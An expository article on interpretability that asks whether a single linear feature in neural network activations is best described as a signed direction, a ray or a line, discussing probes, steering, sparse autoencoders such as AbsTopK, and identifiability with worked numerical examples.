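# Direction, ray or line: the geometric object behind a single linear feature in neural network activations

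## Activations, features and the three candidate objects

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it, rather than from its outputs alone. A common claim in the field is that a network represents a concept as "a direction" in the space of those numbers. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted the papers on Google Scholar that use the name and found two new ones in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

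In this literature, "direction" can mean a line with opposite positive and negative ends, a ray that starts at zero, or a line with no preferred end. The choice makes little practical difference when an input contains a positive amount of a feature, but it matters when the amount is negative or when someone shifts the network's activations along the direction and wants to predict the effect.

### Activations and the linear picture

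A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA-7B, one of two models examined in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025). This list is a vector h, called an activation, and the space V of all the values it could take is called the activation space. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each component reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in.

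A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a film review being favourable or a text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they were not strongly attached to this definition. They decided against counting every function of the input as a feature because "cat" and "car" seem like features, while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two.

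Their account of how features make up an activation has become the standard one. Each feature has its own vector in activation space, and each input has a number, the coefficient, for how much of the feature it contains. The activation is the sum of the products:

h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ and v₂ are feature vectors, a₁ and a₂ are their coefficients, and b is a constant offset that the 2022 formula omits and later versions include. The network may compute the coefficients nonlinearly, since only the last step, from coefficients to activation, has to be linear.

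In a two-dimensional space with b = 0, suppose some property has the feature vector u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. One input produces the activation h1 = 5u = (3, 4), and another produces h2 = −2u = (−1.2, −1.6). The dot product with u, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, recovers the coefficients, giving 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for h1 and −0.72 − 1.28 = −2 for h2.

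Adding a different feature to h1, with vector (1, 0) and coefficient 1, changes the activation to (4, 4) and raises its dot product with u from 5 to 5.6. The extra 0.6 is interference, which arises because the two features' vectors are not perpendicular. If the second vector were (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to u, the dot product would stay at 5. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular vectors, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use nearly perpendicular vectors to represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. The interference is tolerable when few features are present at a time.

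The best-known evidence for the additive picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. In these embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". It is uncertain how far this result generalises. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, scored 75% on one kind of analogy test but below 30% on a larger benchmark. The formula is therefore an approximation whose accuracy depends on the model, the feature and the data.

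### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Researchers mostly find and use feature vectors with a few linear tools. One of these, the probe, is a linear function w·h + b, where this b is a single number. A researcher fits it on labelled examples so that its output indicates whether an input has some property. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which property it is fitted to detect. Lee and colleagues recount that probes trained on a small model of the board game Othello identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing produced many such findings between 2016 and 2019. They also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

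A simpler method takes the mean activation on examples with a property and subtracts the mean on examples without it. The resulting difference-in-means vector, v, is usually used for steering, which means adding α·v to the activations while the model runs, where α is the steering strength. If the model then writes more cheerfully or refuses more requests, the vector has some causal influence on that behaviour.

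A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a list z of coefficients, one for each unit or "latent", and the decoder uses them to build ĥ, an approximation of h. Each latent contributes its coefficient times its decoder vector, a column of W_dec. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on active latents. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had about 16,000 latents for activations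 of roughly 2,300 dimensions.

SAEs can also supply steering vectors. In a well-known case, researchers at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and raising its coefficient made the model write more about the bridge.

The vector used to read a feature may not be the one used to steer it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, which means that features enter the activation linearly, from linear accessibility, which means that a linear function can decode them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes truthfulness, sentiment and refusal as directions that researchers can both probe and manipulate.

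The vector that best reads a feature from an activation can differ from the vector that adds the feature, even when everything is linear, so the two need separate treatment. In the example above, the feature with vector u has a coefficient of exactly 5 in the activation (4, 4), but the dot product with u is 5.6. The probe w = (0, 1.25), which points in a different direction from u, gives the correct value, 1.25 × 4 = 5. It also returns 5 for h1 and −2 for h2.

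### Olah's correction of 2024

*Toy Models* said that features "correspond to directions", and for two years most readers took this as a single claim. Then *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which do not fit on a single line. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the old definition had conflated the idea that a feature is one-dimensional, so that a single vector is enough to describe it, with the idea that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

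Olah reserved the term "linear representation" for a mathematical behaviour with two properties. Composition as addition means that the contributions of features present together add, as u and (1, 0) did above. Intensity as scaling means that a more intense feature makes a larger contribution in the same direction. On this account, (6, 8), which is 10u, represents the same feature as h1 at twice the intensity. The scaled versions of a point form what Olah called a "ray". The contribution shrinks to zero as the feature fades, although a bias may shift where that zero lies.

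Olah thought linearity was far more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods can adapt to features that need more than one dimension, but if features do not add and scale, researchers have to start again on questions as basic as how to interpret a network's weights. His note is informal, and he was not confident that its definitions would last.

The correction doesn't settle whether a coefficient can be negative. Multiplying a contribution by 2 or by one half fits "intensity as scaling". Multiplying it by −1 fits less easily, because intensity sounds like a quantity that stops at zero, as a ray does. The additive formula, however, allows a coefficient of −2.

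### Signed direction, ray and line

One can tell the candidates apart by asking which coefficients may occur and which numbers can multiply the feature vector without changing the object.

A signed direction is a unit vector u whose coefficient may be any real number. Multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its direction, so (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) give the same unit vector. Multiplying by −1 exchanges the two poles. On this reading, h1 has the coefficient 5 and h2 has −2, where the minus sign means that h2 lies towards the opposite pole.

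A ray is the half-line of points a·u with a at least zero. The feature is absent at the origin and has no negative values. Since h2 does not lie on the ray, we take its value from the nearest point on the ray, which is the origin. The feature's value is therefore 5 at h1 and 0 at h2. The leftover −2u needs some other explanation, such as a shifted zero point or a different feature whose vector is −u. Elhage and colleagues observed pairs of features with opposite vectors in their toy networks.

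A line is the one-dimensional subspace that u spans, with no chosen positive direction or unit of length. Any nonzero multiple of u spans the same line. In the projective space P(V), each line through the origin is one point. The activations h1 and h2 correspond to the same point because the ratio of the second entry to the first is 4/3 for both. To report "5" for h1, a researcher has to choose a positive direction and a unit of length. Choosing −u instead of u would turn the 5 into −5, and measuring in units of (3, 4) would turn it into 1.

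| Object | Coefficients allowed | Multiples of the vector that give the same object | h1 = (3, 4) | h2 = (−1.2, −1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed direction | any real number | positive ones | 5 | −2 |
| Ray | zero or above | positive ones | 5 | 0 |
| Line | any, once sign and unit are agreed | all nonzero ones | same point as h2 | same point as h1 |

A unit vector such as (0.6, 0.8) can specify either a signed direction or a ray, which differ only in the coefficients they permit, so the vector alone doesn't show which of them a researcher has found. A line contains less information than either because it has no orientation. A feature vector contains more because its length is also specified. With v = (3, 4), the coefficients of h1 and h2 become 1 and −0.4, but the products a·v, and so the activations, stay the same.

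### Why the choice matters

Published papers switch between these objects, often within a page. Ning and colleagues introduce concepts as "directions (i.e., one-dimensional subspaces)", which makes them lines. A paragraph later, they give each feature a unit vector and a number for its strength or presence, which seems much closer to a ray. Laptev and colleagues write that features occupy "usually one-dimensional lines" and that a feature's magnitude encodes its impact. A magnitude is never negative, so h1 would score 5 and h2 would score 2, which matches no row in the table. The SAEs in the same paper activate a latent only when its input exceeds a threshold, so every latent is a ray if the thresholds are positive.

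The vocabulary is no clearer in more recent work. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) takes the hypothesis to mean that the projection of an activation onto a unit vector u is monotonically related to the presence of a property. If "monotonically" includes decreasing as well as increasing relationships, −u satisfies this definition whenever u does, so the definition doesn't fix an orientation.

This ambiguity matters little while every coefficient is positive, but h2 has a negative coefficient, so a reader has to choose an interpretation. Suppose u stands for favourable sentiment in film reviews. If u is a signed direction, h2 represents an unfavourable review, whereas if u is a ray, h2 represents a review without favourable sentiment, which might be hostile or might only list the cast. If u instead stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, it is hard to say what the opposite would be. Lee and colleagues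 observe that definitions based on pairs of opposites, such as male and female, do not extend naturally to such a feature.

The signed and ray readings predict different effects from steering, so an experiment could in principle decide between them. Steering h2 along u with strength 1 moves it from −2u to −u. On the signed reading, this raises the coefficient from −2 to −1, so the behaviour tied to the feature should already shift. On the ray reading, the coefficient stays at zero, and the feature should not appear until the strength exceeds 2.

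Other interventions depend only on the line. Projecting a feature out means subtracting (u·h)u from the activation h, and replacing u with −u gives the same result. The projection sends both h1 and h2 to the origin. But if the feature is a ray, h2 contained none of it, so the projection removed something else from h2.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) identifies both kinds of intervention in a well-known study of how chat models refuse harmful requests. The study computed one difference-in-means vector and used it in two ways. The first intervention added the vector to activations at its full length, so its sign and size both mattered. The second normalised the vector and projected it out of the activations, so only the line it spans mattered. Both interventions worked, and the study presented them together as evidence for a single refusal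 direction. Yao and colleagues do not dispute either result, but they object that the two operations place the "direction" in different mathematical spaces, so success with one does not by itself confirm what the other assumes.

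## The case for a ray, in which a feature is present or absent

A text can mention the Golden Gate Bridge in passing or be entirely about it, but it can't mention the bridge a negative number of times. An essay on tax law and a description of the Brooklyn Bridge omit the Golden Gate equally. If a coefficient measures how much of a property an input contains, the coefficient for this property can't be negative, so a ray is the right geometric object for it.

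People who favor a ray usually have in mind features that are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues gave the examples of words that refer to Martin Luther King and clauses that describe music, both rare in ordinary text. If the King feature were a signed direction, a text that doesn't mention him would sit midway between two poles, one of which has no obvious meaning. A ray avoids this problem because it has no second pole.

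### How a ReLU autoencoder works

The standard sparse autoencoder implements this view. Its encoder first applies an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. For each latent, the encoder computes w·h + b, where w is that latent's row of the encoder matrix and b is its bias. Suppose one latent has w = u = (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1. The result is 5 − 1 = 4 for h1 = (3, 4) and −2 − 1 = −3 for h2 = (−1.2, −1.6). A third activation, (1, 0), contains only a different feature, but interference gives it a dot product of 0.6 with u, so the result is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

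After the ReLU, the latent's coefficient is 4 for h1 and 0 for the other two. The negative bias filters out the interference in (1, 0), but it also lowers the coefficient for h1 from 5 to 4.

The decoder adds the latents' contributions to a bias, b_dec. If b_dec is zero and the decoder vector is u, this latent contributes (2.4, 3.2) to the reconstruction of h1 and nothing to that of h2. To reconstruct h2, the SAE needs another latent, for example one whose decoder vector is −u.

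Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies an idealised version of the training problem in which the coefficients z need not come from an encoder. Training minimises the average over the data of

‖ĥ − h‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where every coefficient is at least zero and every decoder vector has length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty on active latents, with λ setting its weight. Without the rule about length, training could cheat by doubling a decoder vector and halving its coefficient, which leaves the reconstruction as it was and halves the penalty. The rule also gives the coefficient a plain meaning, as the distance by which the latent moves the reconstruction. Some SAEs instead multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, and Dorrell shows that this gives the same solutions up to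 scale.

Because no coefficient can be negative, the possible reconstructions form a cone with its tip at b_dec. For example, if two latents have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and b_dec is (1, 1), coefficients of 2 and 3 give the reconstruction (3, 4). The possible reconstructions fill the quarter of the plane above and to the right of (1, 1), so they don't include (0, 0), which would need coefficients of −1 and −1. If only one latent is active, the reconstruction lies on a ray that starts at b_dec rather than at the origin. Olah allowed for this shift in his note for Anthropic.

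Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, define the cone without the bias, so its tip is at the origin. They use it to compare dictionaries. A vector that one method finds is recoverable from another method's dictionary if it lies inside that dictionary's cone. This test depends on orientation, since the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (1, 1) but not (−1, −1). If features were lines, the test would have to give the same result for both vectors, because they lie on the same line through the origin.

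A cone can also fill the whole space. Adding a third decoder vector, (−0.6, −0.8), to the other two makes every point of the plane reachable, and a dictionary with thousands of latents may well cover its whole activation space. Sparsity still restricts such an SAE, because only a few latents are active at a time and each reconstruction therefore lies in one of many narrow cones that share a tip.

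### Two features on one line

The strongest argument for rays comes from a calculation in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues asked how a network might store two features, with coefficients x1 and x2, in a single number h. The network could keep one coefficient and discard the other, or it could store the difference, h = x1 − x2, which gives the features the opposite vectors +1 and −1 (an antipodal pair). A later layer can then read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

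| Input (x1, x2) | h = x1 − x2 | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The network reconstructs the first three inputs exactly. It fails on the fourth because the two features partly cancel, leaving the first too weak and the second missing. How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The network therefore makes an error on one input in 400, compared with one in 20 if it had discarded x2.

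The scheme depends on the ReLU. A linear readout would turn the input (0.7, 0) into (0.7, −0.7), giving the second feature a false value every time the first appeared. ReLU turns the −0.7 into zero. More generally, when only feature i is active, at full strength, its interference with feature j adds an error proportional to ReLU(v_i·v_j + b_j)², where b_j is the readout's bias for feature j. If the bias is zero, this error vanishes whenever v_i·v_j is negative. Elhage and colleagues call such interference "free". A linear model has no free interference and never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

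Networks have also learned this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent 400 independent, equally important features in 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the models used half a dimension per feature because they arranged the features in antipodal pairs, although nothing about the features made any two of them opposites. In other experiments, where only one feature of a set could be active at a time, the models also placed those features in opposite directions.

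The two halves of a line can therefore represent unrelated features, in which case each feature corresponds to a ray rather than the whole line. For example, if u represents the Golden Gate Bridge, −u might represent Python error messages. A researcher would then be wrong to interpret a coefficient of −2 as the opposite of the bridge.

Elhage and colleagues drew the value of every active feature in their toy models from the interval between 0 and 1, so the calculation shows what a network can gain if its features are nonnegative, but not that real features are. If x1 could also be −0.4, the stored number would be −0.4, and the readout would give the second feature a strength of 0.4, as if it were present.

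It is also uncertain how often large models would use exact opposites. As features became sparser, the toy models arranged them in other shapes, such as a pentagon of five features in two dimensions, where no vector has an exact opposite. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that these geometries were partly specific to their set-up. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can store. Sharing a line at best doubles the number of features on it. Large models already have room for many more features than dimensions, so they may be under less pressure to form antipodal pairs.

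### What nonnegative coefficients settle

A second argument for nonnegativity concerns identifiability, or whether the data determine the dictionary. With no constraint on the coefficients, two researchers who fit the same kind of model to the same activations could get very different dictionaries, because one can mix the decoder vectors with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the coefficients. Yao and colleagues note that a sparsity penalty reduces this freedom to signed permutations, which reorder the latents and flip some of their signs.

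Sign flips remain possible because (−5)·(−u) equals 5·u, and a penalty on absolute values is the same for both. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) makes this point for signed codes in general. Fixing the length of the dictionary vectors prevents rescaling, but they can still be reordered or flipped in sign. According to *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning* (2015), this is true even when the data come from a known reference dictionary. A signed dictionary with ten latents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good versions that differ only in their signs.

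A nonnegative code cannot contain a value such as −5, so a latent that is active on at least one input has only one possible sign. The only freedom left from the signed permutations is then the order of the latents. The data determine which way the decoder vector points, whereas a researcher with a signed code has to pick the positive pole by convention.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, take nearly the opposite view. Their definition of identifiability treats sign flips as trivial, and they list nonnegativity among the obstacles to identifiability. They point out that trained dictionaries often contain both a vector d and another close to −d. This uses two latents for one line, and classical theory does not handle such nearly parallel vectors well.

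*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that a code with at most m active latents is unique if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2m. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of decoder vectors. An exact antipodal pair is linearly dependent, since d + (−d) = 0, so a dictionary containing one has a spark of 2 and fails the condition even for m = 1. For signed codes, uniqueness does fail, because the activation 3d is both 3 times d and −3 times −d. A nonnegative code permits only the first, so the nonnegativity constraint that produces antipodal pairs also removes this ambiguity.

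Nonnegativity fixes the sign of a latent once training has found it, but it leaves larger ambiguities, such as which latents training finds. Nelson and colleagues show that separate training runs are likely to give different dictionaries and different codes for the same input.

An older argument for nonnegativity comes from image analysis, where non-negative matrix factorisation approximates each picture as a weighted sum of basis images, with no negative weights or pixel values. Since nothing can be subtracted, the basis images for faces tend to be parts, such as noses and mouths. Principal component analysis allows both signs and produces basis images of whole faces, which partly cancel one another when combined. Sums of parts seem a natural way to describe text as well. For example, a French article about the bridge could be described as the sum of a feature for French and a feature for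 the bridge. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find kinds of text on which language models perform differently, gives additive features as its reason for choosing ReLU.

The argument is somewhat weaker for SAEs, which constrain only the coefficients to be nonnegative. The entries of the decoder vectors can be negative, so one latent can still cancel another. For example, a latent for u with coefficient 3 and a latent for −u with coefficient 2 add up to u.

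### Whether the floor at zero is a discovery

One objection is that a ReLU SAE cannot return negative coefficients, so their absence is not evidence about the network. Dorrell calls this constraint "common but non-essential", and *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that it splits two-sided concepts into two latents.

Dorrell's analysis makes the objection precise for activations that vary along a single dimension and an SAE that reconstructs them almost perfectly. The best decoder bias is then the median of the data, and the SAE needs one latent for each side of the median that has data. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5, the median is 0 and one latent is enough. If they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 5, the median is still 0, but the SAE needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors, even if the five values are readings of one smooth quantity.

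The same thing happens in more dimensions. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross. Only four latents were active, one for each arm, although two signed directions would have described the cross just as well. So an antipodal pair in an SAE's dictionary may be either two unrelated features that share a line, as in the toy models, or one two-sided quantity that the SAE has split into two latents.

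Both theory and examples suggest that real SAEs sometimes split a single feature between two latents. Dorrell derived a condition that the latents of any optimal dictionary must meet, and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, though meeting the condition does not prove that a dictionary is optimal. He also recounts that SAEs for Gemma 2 learned antipodal pairs of latents that were active on 10 to 50% of inputs. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative coefficients. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat fire at opposite ends of what looks like a single curve of temperatures.

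In the one-dimensional result, a quantity that sits at its minimum on more than half of inputs gets one latent, with no second latent in the opposite direction. A rare latent with no opposite is therefore some evidence that the underlying quantity is one-sided, even though a ReLU SAE found it. The evidence is weak, because a real dictionary is not guaranteed to be optimal and other latents may represent what the missing one would have.

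Better evidence could come from the network itself, rather than from a ReLU SAE. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU in the readout of their toy model because a real network applies an activation function when it computes with its features. If the later layers that use a feature respond to u·h only above some threshold, the floor is a property of the network, whatever dictionary a researcher fits. We can't assume that they do, because many current language models use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and let some negative values through.

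Another approach is to fit a dictionary whose latents can take either sign, then examine what each side represents. Two-sided latents alone would not refute the ray view, because training could pack two unrelated rays into one latent to save space. It matters more whether the two sides are opposites. When Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) audited the sides blind in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, they rarely found an opposition they could name, as we would expect if most features were rays. This is the closest thing so far to a test of nonnegativity that does not assume nonnegativity from the start.

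Antipodal pairs allow a sharper test. In the table above, the readout of the first feature fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the second was also present. If the bridge and Python error messages share a line in some model, a text that contains both should give a weaker reading for the bridge than a similar text without the error messages. Two ends of a single scale, such as extreme cold and extreme heat, would seldom occur together, and when they did, a middling value would be the correct reading.

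## The case for a signed direction, in which a feature has two opposite poles

Many properties vary between two opposites. A noun is singular or plural, a temperature is low or high, and a film review praises or condemns. On the ray view, such a property needs two features, one for each end. A signed direction represents it with a single feature, because the sign of the coefficient shows which end an input is nearer.

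Word embeddings suggested this view long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Adding the vector "woman" minus "man" to "king" leads to "queen", and subtracting it from "queen" leads back to "king", so one vector represents both changes. On this view, a feature is a displacement between two values of a concept. Lee and colleagues label the vector male→female, and its negative is female→male.

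However, displacements alone can't show that a feature has two poles. Suppose "queen" minus "king" is 4u in some model, where u = (0.6, 0.8) as before. The model might store "king" at some point c and "queen" at c + 4u, so that "queen" has a female feature that "king" lacks. Or it might store "king" at c − 2u and "queen" at c + 2u, on either side of a neutral midpoint. Analogy tests can't distinguish these cases because they measure only the difference, which is 4u in both. Anyone who claims a signed direction therefore also needs a reason to put zero between the two values.

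### A definition for binary concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) turned the displacement view into a definition that many later papers cite. The definition concerns the last step of a language model, which computes a probability for each possible next word. By then, the model has turned the text so far into an activation h at its last layer. It also has a fixed vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. A word's probability is proportional to exp(h·γ), so it rises as the dot product of h and γ grows.

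For Park and colleagues, a concept is anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes. They consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, as in male⇒female. Each concept comes with pairs of words that differ only in its value, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". They define Cone(v) as the set of vectors αv with α > 0. A vector g then represents the concept if, for every pair, the second word's vector minus the first word's lies in Cone(g). (Strictly, this has to hold with probability 1 for a randomly drawn pair.)

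Suppose the difference is (3, 4) for "man" and "woman" and (1.2, 1.6) for "king" and "queen". These are 5u and 2u, where u = (0.6, 0.8), so u and its positive multiples represent male⇒female, but −u does not. If a third pair had the difference −u, the concept would have no representation, even though all three differences would lie on one line. Park and colleagues chose a cone instead of a subspace "because the sign of the difference is significant".

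Reversing the order to female⇒male turns the differences into −5u and −2u, so the vector that represents the concept becomes −u. The representation is unique only "up to positive scaling", so the definition fixes the vector's orientation, relative to the chosen order of the concept's values, but not its length. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, interprets a version of the definition for activations in the same way. The direction encodes the attribute but "not its strength", because every positive multiple has the same qualitative effect.

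Cone(g) looks like a ray without its starting point, but it contains only differences between word vectors, whereas the ray view places the feature's contribution to an activation on the half-line. The activation h can have a dot product of either sign with g, and Park and colleagues prove that this sign predicts which word of a pair is more likely. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are h·γ("queen") − h·γ("king"), which is 2(h·u) in the example. If h·u is 1.5, the log-odds are 3 and "queen" is about 20 times as likely as "king"; if h·u is −1.5, the ratio is reversed. If h·u is zero, the two words are equally likely, which is a good reason to place zero between the feature's two values.

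The size of h·u is harder to interpret. For "woman" against "man", the same 1.5 gives log-odds of 7.5, because the difference for that pair is 5u. Only the sign carries over from one pair to another. Zero is also ambiguous, because h·u could be zero both for a text that leaves the monarch's gender open and for a text about gravel, where gender is irrelevant.

A second theorem concerns steering. Park and colleagues define a companion vector in the space of activations, and adding c times this vector raises the odds of the concept's second value as c increases. Concepts that can vary independently of this one are unaffected. The result holds for all real c, including negative values, whereas a ray would allow only values of zero or more.

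This is weaker support for signed directions than it looks, because it follows almost directly from the formula for the next word, in which log-odds are linear in h. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory applies only to the last layer. Researchers often fit SAEs and steer in earlier layers, where the rest of the network could still turn negative values into zero. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that the method works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens (words or pieces of words) can distinguish.

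### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their definition on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then measured how far the difference between the left-out pair's vectors extended along it. For every concept except thing⇒part, these differences aligned with the direction substantially better than differences between random words did. The alignment was approximate, as they had expected, so real word vectors satisfy the definition loosely at best.

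They also estimated a direction for French⇒Spanish from single words and applied it to random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. As the theory predicts, French passages scored below zero and Spanish passages scored above it. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages. This is better evidence for a signed direction than an analogy, because the zero point came from the theory rather than from a threshold fitted to the passages.

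Subtracting any two rays gives a signed axis, so a negative score on a Spanish-minus-French axis doesn't make French the opposite of Spanish. Suppose a model has one ray for French, (1, 0), and another for Spanish, (0, 1). The difference between them is (−1, 1). A French passage at (3, 0) scores −3 on this axis and a Spanish passage at (0, 3) scores 3, although neither feature ever has a negative coefficient. The signed reading is more convincing when the two values are the only possibilities, as singular and plural are in English, than when they are two languages out of thousands.

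Many concepts have no second value to compare with. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal. It extends the earlier framework to represent such features as vectors, while keeping directions for concepts with a natural contrast. So Park et al., who developed the signed definition, do not apply it to every feature.

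### Sparsity without a floor at zero

If some features have two poles, a ReLU SAE can't represent each one with a single latent. *AbsTopK*, which first appeared in October 2025, presents this limitation as an avoidable design choice. In classical sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, coefficients could take either sign, and the penalty depended only on their size.

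The argument starts from the problem that an SAE encoder solves approximately. Given a dictionary D and a bias b, the ideal code z for an activation h minimises

½‖h − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes and λ is its weight. One can approach the minimum by repeating two steps. The first adjusts z to reduce the reconstruction error, giving a vector u. The second replaces u with the vector z that minimises ½‖z − u‖² + λR(z), a compromise between staying close to u and having a low penalty. Mathematicians call the function that makes this replacement the proximal operator of the penalty.

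Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first step gives u = Dᵀ(h − b), which is a linear map of h plus a constant. An SAE encoder has the same form, but it learns the map and the constant from data instead of taking them from D and b. Its activation function then serves as the proximal operator, so the encoder performs a single round of the procedure.

*AbsTopK* shows that each of three common activation functions is the proximal operator of a different penalty, combined with a rule that no entry of z may be negative. The table shows each function applied to u = (3, −4, 0.8, −0.5), with λ = 0.5 and k = 2.

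| Function | Penalty or limit | Negative entries allowed | Effect on u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sum of absolute values | no | subtracts λ, then replaces negative entries with zero | (2.5, 0, 0.3, 0) |
| JumpReLU | number of nonzero entries | no | keeps entries of at least √(2λ) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK | at most k nonzero entries | no | keeps the k largest entries, if positive | (3, 0, 0.8, 0) |
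| AbsTopK | at most k nonzero entries | yes | keeps the k entries of largest absolute value | (3, −4, 0, 0) |

Keeping a positive entry u adds λ to the loss, and setting it to zero adds u²/2. Keeping it gives the lower loss when u exceeds √(2λ), so JumpReLU's threshold is √(2λ), which is 1 here. For ReLU, subtracting λ has the same effect as the negative bias in the earlier example.

The largest entry of u in absolute value is −4, and all three standard functions set it to zero. AbsTopK keeps it because it limits only the number of active latents. The derivation shows that sparsity and nonnegativity are separate choices, since a small set of active latents can include negative ones.

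*AbsTopK* argues that the nonnegativity rule is harmful for concepts with two poles. Suppose d is the vector for an axis that runs from female to male. A signed code can represent male as 3d and female as −3d, but a nonnegative code needs a second latent for −d or it cannot represent one side of the axis. If the code uses two latents, a researcher who steers with or deletes only one of them controls only half of the concept.

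This argument holds if the model has such an axis, but two latents would be the correct number if male and female were two rays that happened to point in opposite directions.

### How AbsTopK performed

The experiments compared JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK SAEs on activations from the middle layers of the language models GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Every SAE had 16 latents per activation dimension. The main TopK and AbsTopK SAEs allowed about one active latent for every ten dimensions, for example 230 in Gemma2-2B.

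AbsTopK SAEs reconstructed activations with less error than the other two in most of the models and at most sparsity levels. Their reconstructions also degraded the language model's predictions less when substituted for the original activations.

In a case study, *AbsTopK* used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained "man" or "woman". One latent, number 15741, was positive on "man" and negative on "woman", so its two sides had opposite meanings that a person could easily name. But this is a single latent and may not be typical. The two words also never occupy the same position, so a network could have given them separate features in opposite directions, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did with features that never occurred together.

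A later version of *AbsTopK* appeared at ICLR in April 2026. According to an unofficial online summary, it used a language model to judge how many latents had a clear meaning on one or both sides. In layer 12 of Gemma2-2B, 20.2% of AbsTopK latents had opposite meanings on their two sides, compared with 2.6% of TopK latents. Another 56.4% of AbsTopK latents had a clear meaning on only one side. If these second-hand figures are right, a substantial minority of features have two poles, but most look like rays even when the SAE can use both signs.

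The steering experiment tested whether a latent could make a model safer without making it less capable. It measured safety with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Higher scores are better on both. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma2-2B:

| Steering method | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 19.0 |
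| JumpReLU SAE | 48.8 | 69.5 |
| TopK SAE | 49.1 | 69.8 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 51.3 | 70.2 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 51.0 | 70.8 |

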